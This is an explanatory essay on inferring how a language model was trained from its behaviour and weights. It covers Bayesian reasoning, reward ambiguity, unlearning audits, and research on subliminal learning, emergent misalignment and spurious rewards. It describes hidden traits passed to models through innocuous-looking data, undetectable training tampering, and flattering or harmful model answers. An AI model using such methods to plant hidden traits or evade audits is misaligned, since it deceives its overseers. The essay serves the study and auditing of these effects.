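P(H) is the prior probability, meaning how probable H was before the evidence. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. P(H | E) is the posterior probability, meaning how probable H is once we have the evidence. If we write the equation for two hypotheses and divide one by the other, P(E) cancels out, which gives the odds form:

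P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. So the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

If both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, even if both predict it perfectly, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Showing that a reward for flattery would almost certainly produce flattery therefore doesn't favour that explanation over distillation from a flattering teacher, if distillation would produce flattery just as reliably. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *A System of Logic*, which Stanford quotes, that a hypothesis is not probably true merely because it accounts for all the known phenomena, since two conflicting hypotheses may both do so.

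Bayes' theorem has no term for how well a hypothesis explains the evidence, but Lipton thought that explanatory considerations can help us choose the priors and likelihoods when we have no statistics. Van Fraassen objected to also giving the best explanation a bonus on top of what the theorem allows, because someone who did so could accept a series of bets that each looked fair but together guaranteed a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abduction replies that such a rule might still have advantages, such as reaching a high probability for the true hypothesis sooner. The example below does not use a bonus.

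### An invented example

Suppose a model flatters its users, and an investigator considers three possible sources: a reward for flattery, the pretraining text, and distillation from a teacher model that flatters. The investigator assumes that exactly one is the main source. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Reward for flattery | Pretraining text | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
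| Likelihood: the model flatters | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Probability after this clue** | **0.56** | **0.22** | **0.22** |
| Likelihood: the base model does not flatter | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Probability after this clue** | **0.69** | **0.03** | **0.28** |
| Likelihood: a rare phrase peculiar to the teacher appears | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| **Probability after this clue** | **0.08** | **0.004** | **0.92** |

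To update on the flattery, the investigator multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.45, 0.18 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.81, gives 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. The probability of a reward given the flattery is therefore 0.56, even though the probability of flattery given a reward is 0.9. The flattery is some evidence against pretraining text, but it doesn't help the investigator choose between a reward and distillation, whose odds remain 0.5 to 0.2, or 2.5 to 1.

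The investigator then tests the base model and finds that it does not flatter. This nearly eliminates pretraining text as the explanation, because a model that learned flattery from that text would probably flatter before any further training. The probability that a reward caused the flattery rises to 0.69, but the test does not help separate reward from distillation. Both happen after pretraining and predict the same result, so the odds stay at 2.5 to 1 in favour of the reward, as they were at the start.

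The rare phrase is 30 times as probable under distillation as under a reward, so it changes the odds from 2.5 to 1 in favour of the reward to 12 to 1 in favour of distillation. It does not help distinguish a reward from pretraining text, since the phrase is equally improbable under both. It also does not explain why the teacher flatters, which might itself be the result of a reward.

This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.01, the probability that the phrase would appear if the flattery had not come from the teacher's outputs. That figure could be too low, because a developer might train a model on the teacher's answers to mathematics problems and separately reward it for flattery. If half of the models whose flattery came from a reward or from pretraining text had also trained on the teacher's outputs for some other purpose, the phrase would appear with a probability of about 0.155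 under either of those explanations. The final probabilities would then be 0.55 for a reward and 0.42 for distillation. The phrase would still be good evidence that the model had trained on the teacher's outputs, but much weaker evidence that its flattery came from them.

### Are the clues independent?

Multiplying the likelihoods in this way assumes that the clues are independent given each history, meaning that if we already knew which history was true, learning one clue would not change the probability of another. This assumption is easy to break, for example with a second phrase peculiar to the teacher. If the investigator gave that phrase the same likelihoods as the first, the odds in favour of distillation over a reward would jump from 12:1 to 360:1.

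But both phrases might come from the same web page of copied chatbot conversations. A model rewarded for flattery that had picked up one phrase from that page could well have picked up the other. Suppose that, once the first phrase has appeared, the second has a probability of 0.3 if the model was rewarded for flattery and 0.6 if it was distilled. The second phrase then only doubles the odds, to 24 to 1. Investigators can avoid assuming independence by estimating the likelihood of each clue given the clues already used, but those estimates are harder to make.

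### Adding an unknown cause

The probabilities in the table add up to 1 only because the investigator assumed the list was complete. An obvious response to the bad-lot objection is to add "some other cause" to the list. Suppose the investigator gives it a prior of 0.1 and reduces the other priors in proportion, to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The investigator must then decide how probable the three clues would be under an unknown cause.

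Say that an unknown cause predicts the flattery and the base model's behaviour as well as a reward does, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8. The result then depends on the rare phrase:

| Likelihood of the phrase under an unknown cause | Final probability of an unknown cause | Final probability of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

There is no good way to choose between these rows. "Some other cause" covers many different hypotheses, and its likelihood is an average of theirs, weighted by how probable each one is. Nobody can calculate that average without knowing what the hypotheses are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abduction raises the same objection to adding a "none of the above" hypothesis to a list of scientific theories, since that hypothesis makes no concrete predictions. The prior of 0.1 is also hard to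 defend, because someone persuaded by Kyle Stanford's historical argument might choose a much higher figure.

The odds between distillation and a reward are 12 to 1 in every row, because they depend only on those two hypotheses. This supports Kuipers's weaker conclusion. The investigator can say that distillation is much more probable than a reward without knowing which explanations are missing from the list. To say that distillation is probably the source, the investigator also has to judge how much probability to leave for all other explanations.

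Naming a missing cause makes it testable. For example, the model's developer and the teacher's developer might have bought sample answers from the same contractor, whose writers often used compliments and the rare phrase. This explanation could predict all three clues as well as distillation does. In that case, the clues wouldn't count against it, but the contractor's invoices might.

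## Why different training can produce the same behaviour

In the invented example, the flattery, the base model's behaviour and the rare phrase fitted distillation and a shared contractor equally well. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. An investigator then needs to know whether more evidence would help, and what kind.

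### Will more evidence help?

Hypotheses about a model's training often agree only on the evidence collected so far. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar called this transient underdetermination. For example, training that rewarded flattery could explain why a chatbot flatters users in its provider's app, but so could a hidden instruction to be encouraging. Testing the same model without the instruction could separate the two explanations, because flattery learned in training should persist.

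Other hypotheses make the same predictions about every possible observation. Van Fraassen gave an example from Newton's mechanics, in which everything we could observe would be the same whether the universe as a whole was at rest or moving at a constant speed.

Suppose two newspapers publish the same agency report word for word, and a developer downloads one copy to train a model. If everything else about the training is the same, the weights will be identical whichever copy the developer used. Examining the model, including its weights, can't reveal which newspaper's website the text came from, but checking the developer's download log could. A claim that two training histories can't be distinguished therefore has to specify the kind of evidence being considered.

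### Losing information between training and behaviour

The same limit applies to training in general. Training produces the weights and the weights produce the behaviour, so a past event that made no difference to the weights cannot affect the behaviour. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) explains the theorem behind this, the data processing inequality, while discussing what can be inferred from living things about their ancestors.

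The theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much we learn on average about one variable by observing another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. If the variables are independent, the mutual information is zero. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Applied to a model, the inequality is:

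I(history; behaviour) ≤ I(history; weights)

Suppose a developer chose one of four equally likely training histories, and an investigator can observe only whether the model flatters.

| Training history | Weights | Does the model flatter? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on complimentary answers from website A | W₁ | Yes |
| Fine-tuned on the same answers from website B | W₁ | Yes |
| Rewarded for flattery | W₂ | Yes |
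| None of these | W₃ | No |

Identifying which of the four equally likely histories a model had takes 2 bits of information. The weights provide only 1.5 bits because they don't distinguish between the two websites. Knowing whether the model flatters provides 0.81 bits, because three of the histories lead to flattery. Studying how it flatters might also separate the reward from the sample answers, which would raise the total to 1.5 bits, the most that any study of its behaviour could provide.

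The inequality holds only if, once we know the weights, learning the history does not help us predict the outputs any better. This is true when investigators run the model on their own computers. It may be false for an online service, because a developer that rewarded flattery during training may also be more likely to write a hidden instruction telling the model to be encouraging. The service's answers could then contain a clue about the training that the weights do not.

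The theorem also sets only an upper limit. Some differences in weights have no effect on behaviour. In many networks, for instance, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output. Information can also be present in the weights without anyone being able to extract it. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions and for some kinds of model, that no feasible examination of the finished model can detect certain tampering during training.

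### When a process erases its past

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the past as easily as the future. Sober and Steel point out that this would require the world to be one-to-one as well as deterministic, meaning that different pasts never led to the same present. Training doesn't meet that condition, however predictable it is, because training on either newspaper's copy of the report produces the same model.

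A random process, however, can preserve good evidence of its past. Sober and Steel give the example of a system with two states, 0 and 1, in which a past 0 leads to a present 0 with probability 0.96 and a past 1 leads to a present 1 with probability 0.98. If we observe 0, the likelihood ratio in favour of a past 0 is 0.96/0.02, or 48. This is strong evidence for a past 0, although the past state may still have been 1, and probably was if 0 was rare enough to begin with.

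Inferring the starting point is harder if such changes go on for a long time. Sober and Steel cite a theorem showing that the information the present state carries about the starting point decays exponentially towards zero. The theorem requires that the next state depends only on the current one, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the system doesn't move in a fixed cycle.

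In practice, later training doesn't always erase the effects of earlier training. Developers stop training after a finite number of steps, and they change the data and the size of the updates along the way, so the probabilities don't stay constant. How much survives has to be measured. In the OLMo 2 experiment, most of the average effect of seeing a document once survived post-training.

Sober and Steel also show that the kind of process matters, using a standard model of evolution. In a population of fixed size, every individual has trait A or trait B, and at each step one individual copies itself and one dies. Without mutation, the population eventually becomes all A or all B and stays that way. Suppose all 100 individuals in a population now have A. How strongly does this favour the hypothesis that all 100 had A at some time in the distant past over the hypothesis that only five did?

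If the changes were pure chance, the probability of ending up with all A equals A's original share of the population. The likelihood ratio for starting at 100 per cent A rather than 5 per cent is therefore 1/0.05, or 20, however long ago the start was. If A was an advantage or a disadvantage, the ratio for starting numbers i and j is (1 − cⁱ)/(1 − cʲ), where c is below 1 for an advantage and above 1 for a disadvantage. With c = 0.9 the ratio falls to about 2.4, because A would have had about a 41 per cent chance of taking over even from five individuals. With c = 1.1 it rises to more than 22,000, because a harmful trait would hardly ever have taken over from so few.

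Darwin noticed the same problem with inferring ancestry from resemblance. Whales and fish both have fins because fins help animals swim, so their shared fins are poor evidence that they are closely related. Shared traits that are useless or harmful are much better evidence that two species are closely related.

The principle applies well to language models. Many developers train their models to please users, so two models may both be polite, well organised and quick to apologise without sharing any training data. A habit that no developer would reward, such as always misspelling the same obscure place name, is better evidence of a shared source. However, in Sober and Steel's model, selection that favours whichever trait is already in the majority preserves more information about the past than chance does. Similarly, a reward that strengthened whatever a model already tended to do could make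 an earlier stage of its training easier to recognise.

Sober and Steel add that the data processing inequality applies along a single chain of causes, and that branching can make up for some of the lost information. A remote ancestor with a hundred living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with two. Likewise, an investigator with 20 models that different companies fine-tuned from the same base model may learn more about the base model than about any one company's fine-tuning.

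### Different rewards, same choices

Investigators who suspect that training rewarded flattery want to infer the reward from the model's behaviour. Researchers call this kind of problem inverse reinforcement learning. An agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a numerical reward at each step. The task is to infer the reward from the agent's policy, which is the probability that it chooses each action in each state. For a language model, the state could be the text so far and the action the next token.

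The difficulty is that many rewards lead to the same policy. One way to produce them is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for moving from state s to state s′, and R′ is the new one. The potential, Φ, assigns a number to every state and must be zero wherever the task ends. The discount rate, γ, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now.

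Suppose an agent can reach its destination through M or through N, and γ = 1, so later rewards count in full. The route through M gives rewards of 0 and then 1, while the route through N gives 0 and then 0. If Φ(N) = 10 and Φ is zero everywhere else, the agent gains an extra 10 on arriving at N and loses 10 on leaving it.

| Route | Original rewards | Original total | New rewards | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
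| Through M | 0, then 1 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 |
| Through N | 0, then 0 | 0 | 10, then −10 | 0 |

The best route is still the one through M, so an agent that maximises its total reward behaves the same way under both reward functions, even though someone reading the second might think its designer badly wanted the agent to visit N. This holds for any potential, because the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering it. It also holds when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, the agent receives 9 on entering N and −10 on leaving, but the −10 comes a step later and is discounted to −9, so the total is still 0.

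*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Which ones do depends on how the agent turns rewards into choices.

If the agent always acts optimally, its policy shows which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are than the alternatives. The agent would take the route through M whether the route through N was worth 0.9 or minus a million.

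An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward. In the "Boltzmann-rational" model, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A measures how good the action is compared with the best one and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. With β = 1, the agent chooses M about 73 per cent of the time if its routes are worth 1 and 0, but only about 52 per cent of the time if they are worth 1 and 0.9, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of ambiguity still remain: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 6 have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 10.

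### When the agent's competence is also unknown

These results assume the investigator knows how the agent makes its choices. Without that knowledge, the ambiguity is much greater. An agent with β = 2 and a difference of 0.5 between the routes also chooses M about 73 per cent of the time, so the investigator cannot tell from its choices alone whether it has a weak preference that it follows reliably or a stronger one that it follows less reliably. The investigator cannot even distinguish an agent that perfectly maximises a reward from one that perfectly minimises its negative, because the two behave identically.

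Preferring simpler explanations does not exclude all the absurd ones. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied a learner that has to infer both an agent's reward and its way of choosing from a single stream of behaviour. They proved that preferring the simplest combination of the two always leaves some degenerate solutions possible, as Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

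Inferring training history is a little easier for language models, because we know that reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common. We can therefore dismiss the hypothesis that training rewarded plain speaking and the model systematically learned the opposite. We know this from how the algorithm works, so we aren't relying on the behaviour we're trying to interpret. But a model that flatters in 70 per cent of conversations may have received a large reward for flattery over a short period of training or a small one over a long period, and we can't determine which from the algorithm alone.

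Finding a reward that fits a model's behaviour is not evidence that the developer used one in training, because an investigator can always find a reward that fits, such as one that gives the agent a high score for doing whatever it already does. The investigator could even find a reward that fits a chatbot that learned flattery entirely from sample answers, with no reward in its training.

### Which assumptions and tasks reduce the ambiguity?

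Investigators can narrow down the possible rewards by making assumptions, for example that the reward depends only on the current state and the action, not the outcome. This removes the ambiguity between rewards of 4 and 6 and rewards of 0 and 10, but the conclusion is unreliable if the assumption is wrong. Skalse and Abate note that simple models of choice differ observably from real human behaviour, and that nobody can realistically remove every such error. They were writing about inferring people's preferences, but an investigator who assumes a half-trained chatbot acts optimally runs a similar risk.

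Watching the same agent in several tasks requires fewer assumptions about the reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity, whereas most sources of data about a single environment seem to be ambiguous in similar ways. In the example with two routes, suppose the journey ends as soon as the agent reaches M or N. Under the original reward, both choices give a reward of 0, so the agent has no preference. Under the new reward, N gives 10, so the agent chooses N. Data from the shorter task can therefore distinguish the two rewards, even though no amount of data from the full journey could.

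Changing the probabilities can also help distinguish the two rewards. If the outcome worth 4 under one reward and 0 under the other now occurs nine times in ten, the action is worth 4.2 on average under the first reward and 1 under the second. An agent offered a guaranteed 3 instead would take it only under the second reward.

The same example shows why it is risky to rely on an inferred reward in new conditions. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the environment changes in enough places, a reward inferred from the old environment may rule out almost nothing the agent could do in the new one. This doesn't matter for predicting the agent in the original environment, where all the remaining rewards lead to the same prediction. But a developer repairing a reward that produced flattery needs to know which of those rewards was used in training.

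Some evidence from the training process is more informative than the finished policy. In theory, an investigator could determine the reward for everything that can actually happen from unlimited comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, if the mistakes of the people making them followed the Boltzmann pattern. Real comparisons are limited in number, and their errors don't follow that pattern exactly. Still, an investigator may learn things about the reward from a developer's file of human ratings that they couldn't learn from any conversation with the model.

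### Can different data account for the same weights?

Even an investigator who has the weights may be unable to tell what data the developer used. The two copies of the agency report show that different sources can produce identical weights when their text is the same. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, made the much stronger claim that even datasets with no examples in common can produce identical weights.

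Thudi and colleagues studied unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of particular data from a model, for example because someone has withdrawn consent. One way to check that this has worked is to ask whether the model's new weights could have come from training without the data. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical bricks, you can't tell from the castle whose brick was used.

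Different examples can change a model in the same way because training software usually processes examples in batches and averages the changes they call for. If two examples call for changes of 2 and 8 to a weight, and two others call for 4 and 6, both pairs change it by 5. A real model has far more weights, and the averages have to match for all of them at once. Thudi and colleagues proved that as the batches grow, the probability that two datasets from the same source can reproduce each other's updates approaches 1, for any fixed margin of error above zero. In a small test with a model that recognises handwritten digits, they found substitutes that reproduced individual updates to within about 10⁻⁶. They concluded that a developer can't use the weights or a log of the training steps to prove that an example was left out, so an auditor has to check the training process itself. *Can Membership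 Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) argued on similar grounds that a model's owner could plausibly deny using most of its training examples, though not unusual ones.

To judge whether an error of 10⁻⁶ is negligible, an auditor has to compare it with the error in an honest record. Repeating a training step can give a slightly different result because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences for the same kind of digit model and found that they were typically about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics card and 10⁻⁷ on a different one.

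By this standard, existing substitutes are usually easy to detect. When every example in a batch had to be different, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the honest ones at ordinary precision, and about 100 times as large in the least precise number format tested. Results varied more when only one example had to change. Some substitutes had errors close to the honest range, especially in the imprecise format, while others missed it by a factor of nearly 100,000.

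The theorem and the measurements are compatible because the theorem assumes a fixed margin of error and batches that can grow without limit, while a real auditor uses a tiny margin and batches of limited size. The difference between two random averages shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so making it 10,000 times smaller through batch size alone would require batches 100 million times as large.

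Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, explain mathematically why good substitutes are rare. They show that, under certain conditions, the volume of the set of all possible examples that reproduce a given update within a margin ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2). Here d is the number of values in an example, and r is roughly the number of ways to vary the example that barely affect the update. If d − r is 100, halving the margin divides this bound by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Someone is therefore very unlikely to find a substitute by chance, and a deliberately constructed one would probably look unlike normal data, which an auditor could check for. This argument applies better to images than to text, because pixel values can vary almost continuously but text consists of separate tokens.

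Researchers disagree about how much error an auditor should accept. Teodora Baluta and colleagues argued for none, because computations on the original hardware and software can be made exactly repeatable, and they proved that existing methods of faking a training record cannot produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues reply that the original hardware is often unavailable. In one of their tests, an honest record from a different graphics card was off by as much as 10⁻⁶, so an auditor who allowed an error of only 10⁻⁸ would have wrongly accused an honest developer. They leave open whether better methods could produce an exact match, but conjecture that finding one made of valid examples may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. The largest model they tested had 5.7 million weights, very few compared with a modern chatbot.

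These findings help auditors who have checkpoints and a full record of the training steps. They are much less useful to someone who can only query the model, because two models can seem identical to that person even when their weights are not close. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average effect of one exposure to a document was too small to notice without counting many thousands of answers. Different datasets could easily produce models that agree that closely on the questions an outsider thinks to ask.

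## Experiments in which the obvious training history is wrong

A training history can fit a model's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. This causes trouble when the wrong history is the one most people would think of first, whereas a history that no investigator would seriously propose misleads nobody. Researchers have produced several of these troublesome cases by training models themselves.

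### Reciting text deleted from the training data

When a model continues a long passage word for word, the obvious inference is that the passage was in its training data, since a long exact match is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 25 exactly. For each model, they then deleted the correctly completed passages from its training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

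When researchers deleted only exact copies of 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest, it still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. When they also deleted text that matched a passage only in part, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. Many of the surviving completions had near copies elsewhere in the data, or shorter stretches of the same text. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage.

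Whether a passage is "in the training data" depends on how close a copy has to be. Researchers usually count a passage as present if the data contain at least one of its n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Suppose a website reprints a 50-token passage but changes every tenth token. The longest run the two versions share is nine tokens, so the passage counts as present if n is 8, the value Llama 3's developers used, but not if n is 10. A model trained on several such reprints, each with different tokens changed, could still learn the original, because each token is unchanged in most of them.

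The results give rough likelihood ratios. The original model completed all the passages, because Liu and colleagues selected ones that it completed, while the model trained without exact copies completed 40 per cent. For passages like these, a completion favours "the data contained an exact copy" over "the data contained no exact copy" by at most about 1/0.4, or 2.5. It favours "the data contained a full or partial copy" over "the data contained neither" by up to about 1/0.01, or 100. The completion is therefore weak evidence of an exact copy but strong evidence of at least a partial copy. This difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a developer downloaded one particular web page, though it may not matter to a newspaper complaining about the use of its article.

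Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models to complete six chosen texts using data that contained none of the texts' n-grams. One of their methods was to train on many overlapping fragments, each shorter than n tokens. A developer could do this with a blog post published the same day, and a search of the training data for the post's n-grams would find nothing. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the developer would need to have the post to cut it into fragments. Someone who saw the model complete the post and concluded that the developer had used it would be right, even though the post was not "in the training data" by the usual definition.

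### A preference passed on through numbers

If a chatbot says that its favourite animal is the cat, someone might infer that it was trained on text praising cats. A developer who found only numbers in the fine-tuning data would probably conclude that the preference came from somewhere else.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that both conclusions can be wrong because of an effect they called subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the teacher's answers, which never mention cats. The student may then choose the cat when asked about its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"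 as an example of a student's reply.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model. The teacher's preference can come from fine-tuning instead of an instruction. Other researchers have used unrelated data to pass on harmful behaviour and attitudes to political figures.

The effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student come from the same model and so start with the same weights. This is probably because the student is then learning to answer without the instruction as it would have answered with it. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the model produces, and training can reproduce those changes by giving the student the preference that caused them. In a model with different weights, the same numbers may have no connection with cats. However, Hu and colleagues cite recent work in which a trait also passed between different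 models when the teacher answered questions on a broad range of subjects.

Even with a shared starting point, whether the student acquires the trait depends partly on the method of fine-tuning. Researchers commonly use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to this method. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the GPT results hard to explain. But LoRA in its usual form isn't necessary, since Hu and colleagues produced the effect in models that hadn't shown it before by training only the embedding matrix, the part that turns tokens into numbers. They got a similar improvement by adding meaningless tokens to the student's instructions.

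### Recovering the hidden instruction

If the number sequences carry information about cats, someone might be able to extract it. Hu and colleagues look for the instruction that makes the teacher's answers most probable. They write the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to an answer) under a candidate instruction s as:

L(s) = H + D(s*, s)

Here s* is the teacher's actual instruction. H measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and is the same for every candidate. D measures how much the answers expected under s differ from those expected under s*. It is never negative and is zero when s is s*. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other instruction makes it zero. Unlimited, unfiltered data and a perfect search would therefore be enough to identify the instruction exactly.

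There are too many possible instructions to test them all. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, starts by replacing the instruction with 128 lists of numbers and adjusting them until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the model to repeat its instructions, which turns the numbers into readable text. The model often produces generic text, so SALVE builds the instruction sentence by sentence. In each round it generates 64 possible continuations, tests how well the model predicts 256 of the teacher's answers with each one, and keeps the best four.

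Hu and colleagues tried this on data from a Qwen model that they had instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. When they gave the model the instructions SALVE had recovered, it chose that animal 88 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent under the true instructions and 5 per cent under Qwen's default ones. The best method from earlier work named the animal in 7 attempts, and seven other methods never did.

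A good fit was not enough to identify the animal. The true instructions had an average loss of 0.410, SALVE's had 0.437 and Qwen's default ones had 0.516. One unsuccessful method reached 0.452 with strings that were very improbable as English. These strings predicted the numbers almost as well as SALVE's instructions, but the investigator could learn nothing about the animal from them. Requiring a readable explanation helped SALVE find the right one.

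SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had failed to change the student's preference. A student that shows no preference for cats may therefore have trained on data from a teacher that preferred them. The method also worked on real preference data, in which each example contains two answers and a label for the better one. Researchers had selected the existing examples that agreed most strongly with a hidden instruction, and had not written any to express the trait. A developer could read every example in such a dataset without finding anything wrong.

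All of this requires the training data and a copy of the original model, so it wouldn't help someone who can only ask the student questions.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code, meaning programs with flaws that an attacker could exploit, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of such answers. Someone who saw only the answers might wrongly suspect that the models had been trained to be malicious, or at least trained on a wide range of malicious text. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and later studies found it after training on other narrow sets of bad examples.

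Since different datasets have much the same effect, the broad misbehaviour is poor evidence of which one a developer used. Suppose one company fine-tunes a model on insecure code, another uses bad medical advice, and both models start recommending fraud. An investigator who asked the models only about money could not tell them apart, and might wrongly conclude that both companies had trained on examples of fraud. The misbehaviour is even weaker evidence of what the companies wanted. The first might have been building a tool to recognise insecure code and never checked how the model answered anything else.

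The misbehaviour is also uneven, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* A model may answer some test questions badly and others well, so investigators who choose different questions can reach different conclusions about the same model. Zhang and colleagues recorded the models' activations on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning, and could use these to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This suggests that earlier training helps determine which questions a model answers badly, even though the narrow fine-tuning triggers the misbehaviour.

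Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. The changes overlapped moderately or strongly, which would be surprising if the model had learned only a fact about code. They then varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This is weak evidence that the broad effect is hard to avoid, since other schedules might succeed.

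### Better maths scores from random rewards

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to solve maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's score then rises, the obvious explanation is that rewarding correct answers taught it to solve more problems.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with either correct or random rewards. Correct rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers often did little for models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

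The result is puzzling because random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If a coin toss decides every reward, a correct answer is as likely to lose probability as to gain it.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to a bias in GRPO itself. To keep training stable, GRPO uses "clipping", which stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the increase passes a limit, typically 20 per cent. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but a token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never restricts its increase. Over many random updates,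 this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Before training with uninformative rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python-style code to solve problems in 65 per cent of its answers, though it could not run the code. Afterwards, it did so in over 90 per cent. Its answers were more accurate when it used code.

On this account, the model learned the useful habit in earlier training, and the random rewards only made it more frequent.

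### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues proposed instead that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. From this partial text, the model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen's rate of exact reproduction fell to zero on LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5.

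They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also arose because Shao and colleagues measured the starting score using a chat format that the base model handled badly. Without that format, the base model scored much higher, and much of the apparent improvement was the trained model catching up with that score.

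Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. After training with wrong rewards, Qwen assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both. Yan and colleagues could raise or lower Qwen's performance on the leaked problems by strengthening or weakening particular units in its middle layers. However, Qwen also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Memorised answers can't explain this improvement, which Yan and colleagues suggest came from learning to set out solutions better.

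Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, raised another possibility in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. He suggested that Qwen's developers may have trained it on rewritten versions of well-known test problems, because it remained accurate when researchers changed the numbers in them. He added that nobody can be sure without the training data. Liu and colleagues' experiment makes his suggestion more plausible, since it showed that a model can learn to recite a text from near copies. The completions that Wu and colleagues obtained from Qwen are strong evidence that it trained on the problems or something very close to them, but not that it trained on the test set itself.

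### Random rewards on problems no model had seen

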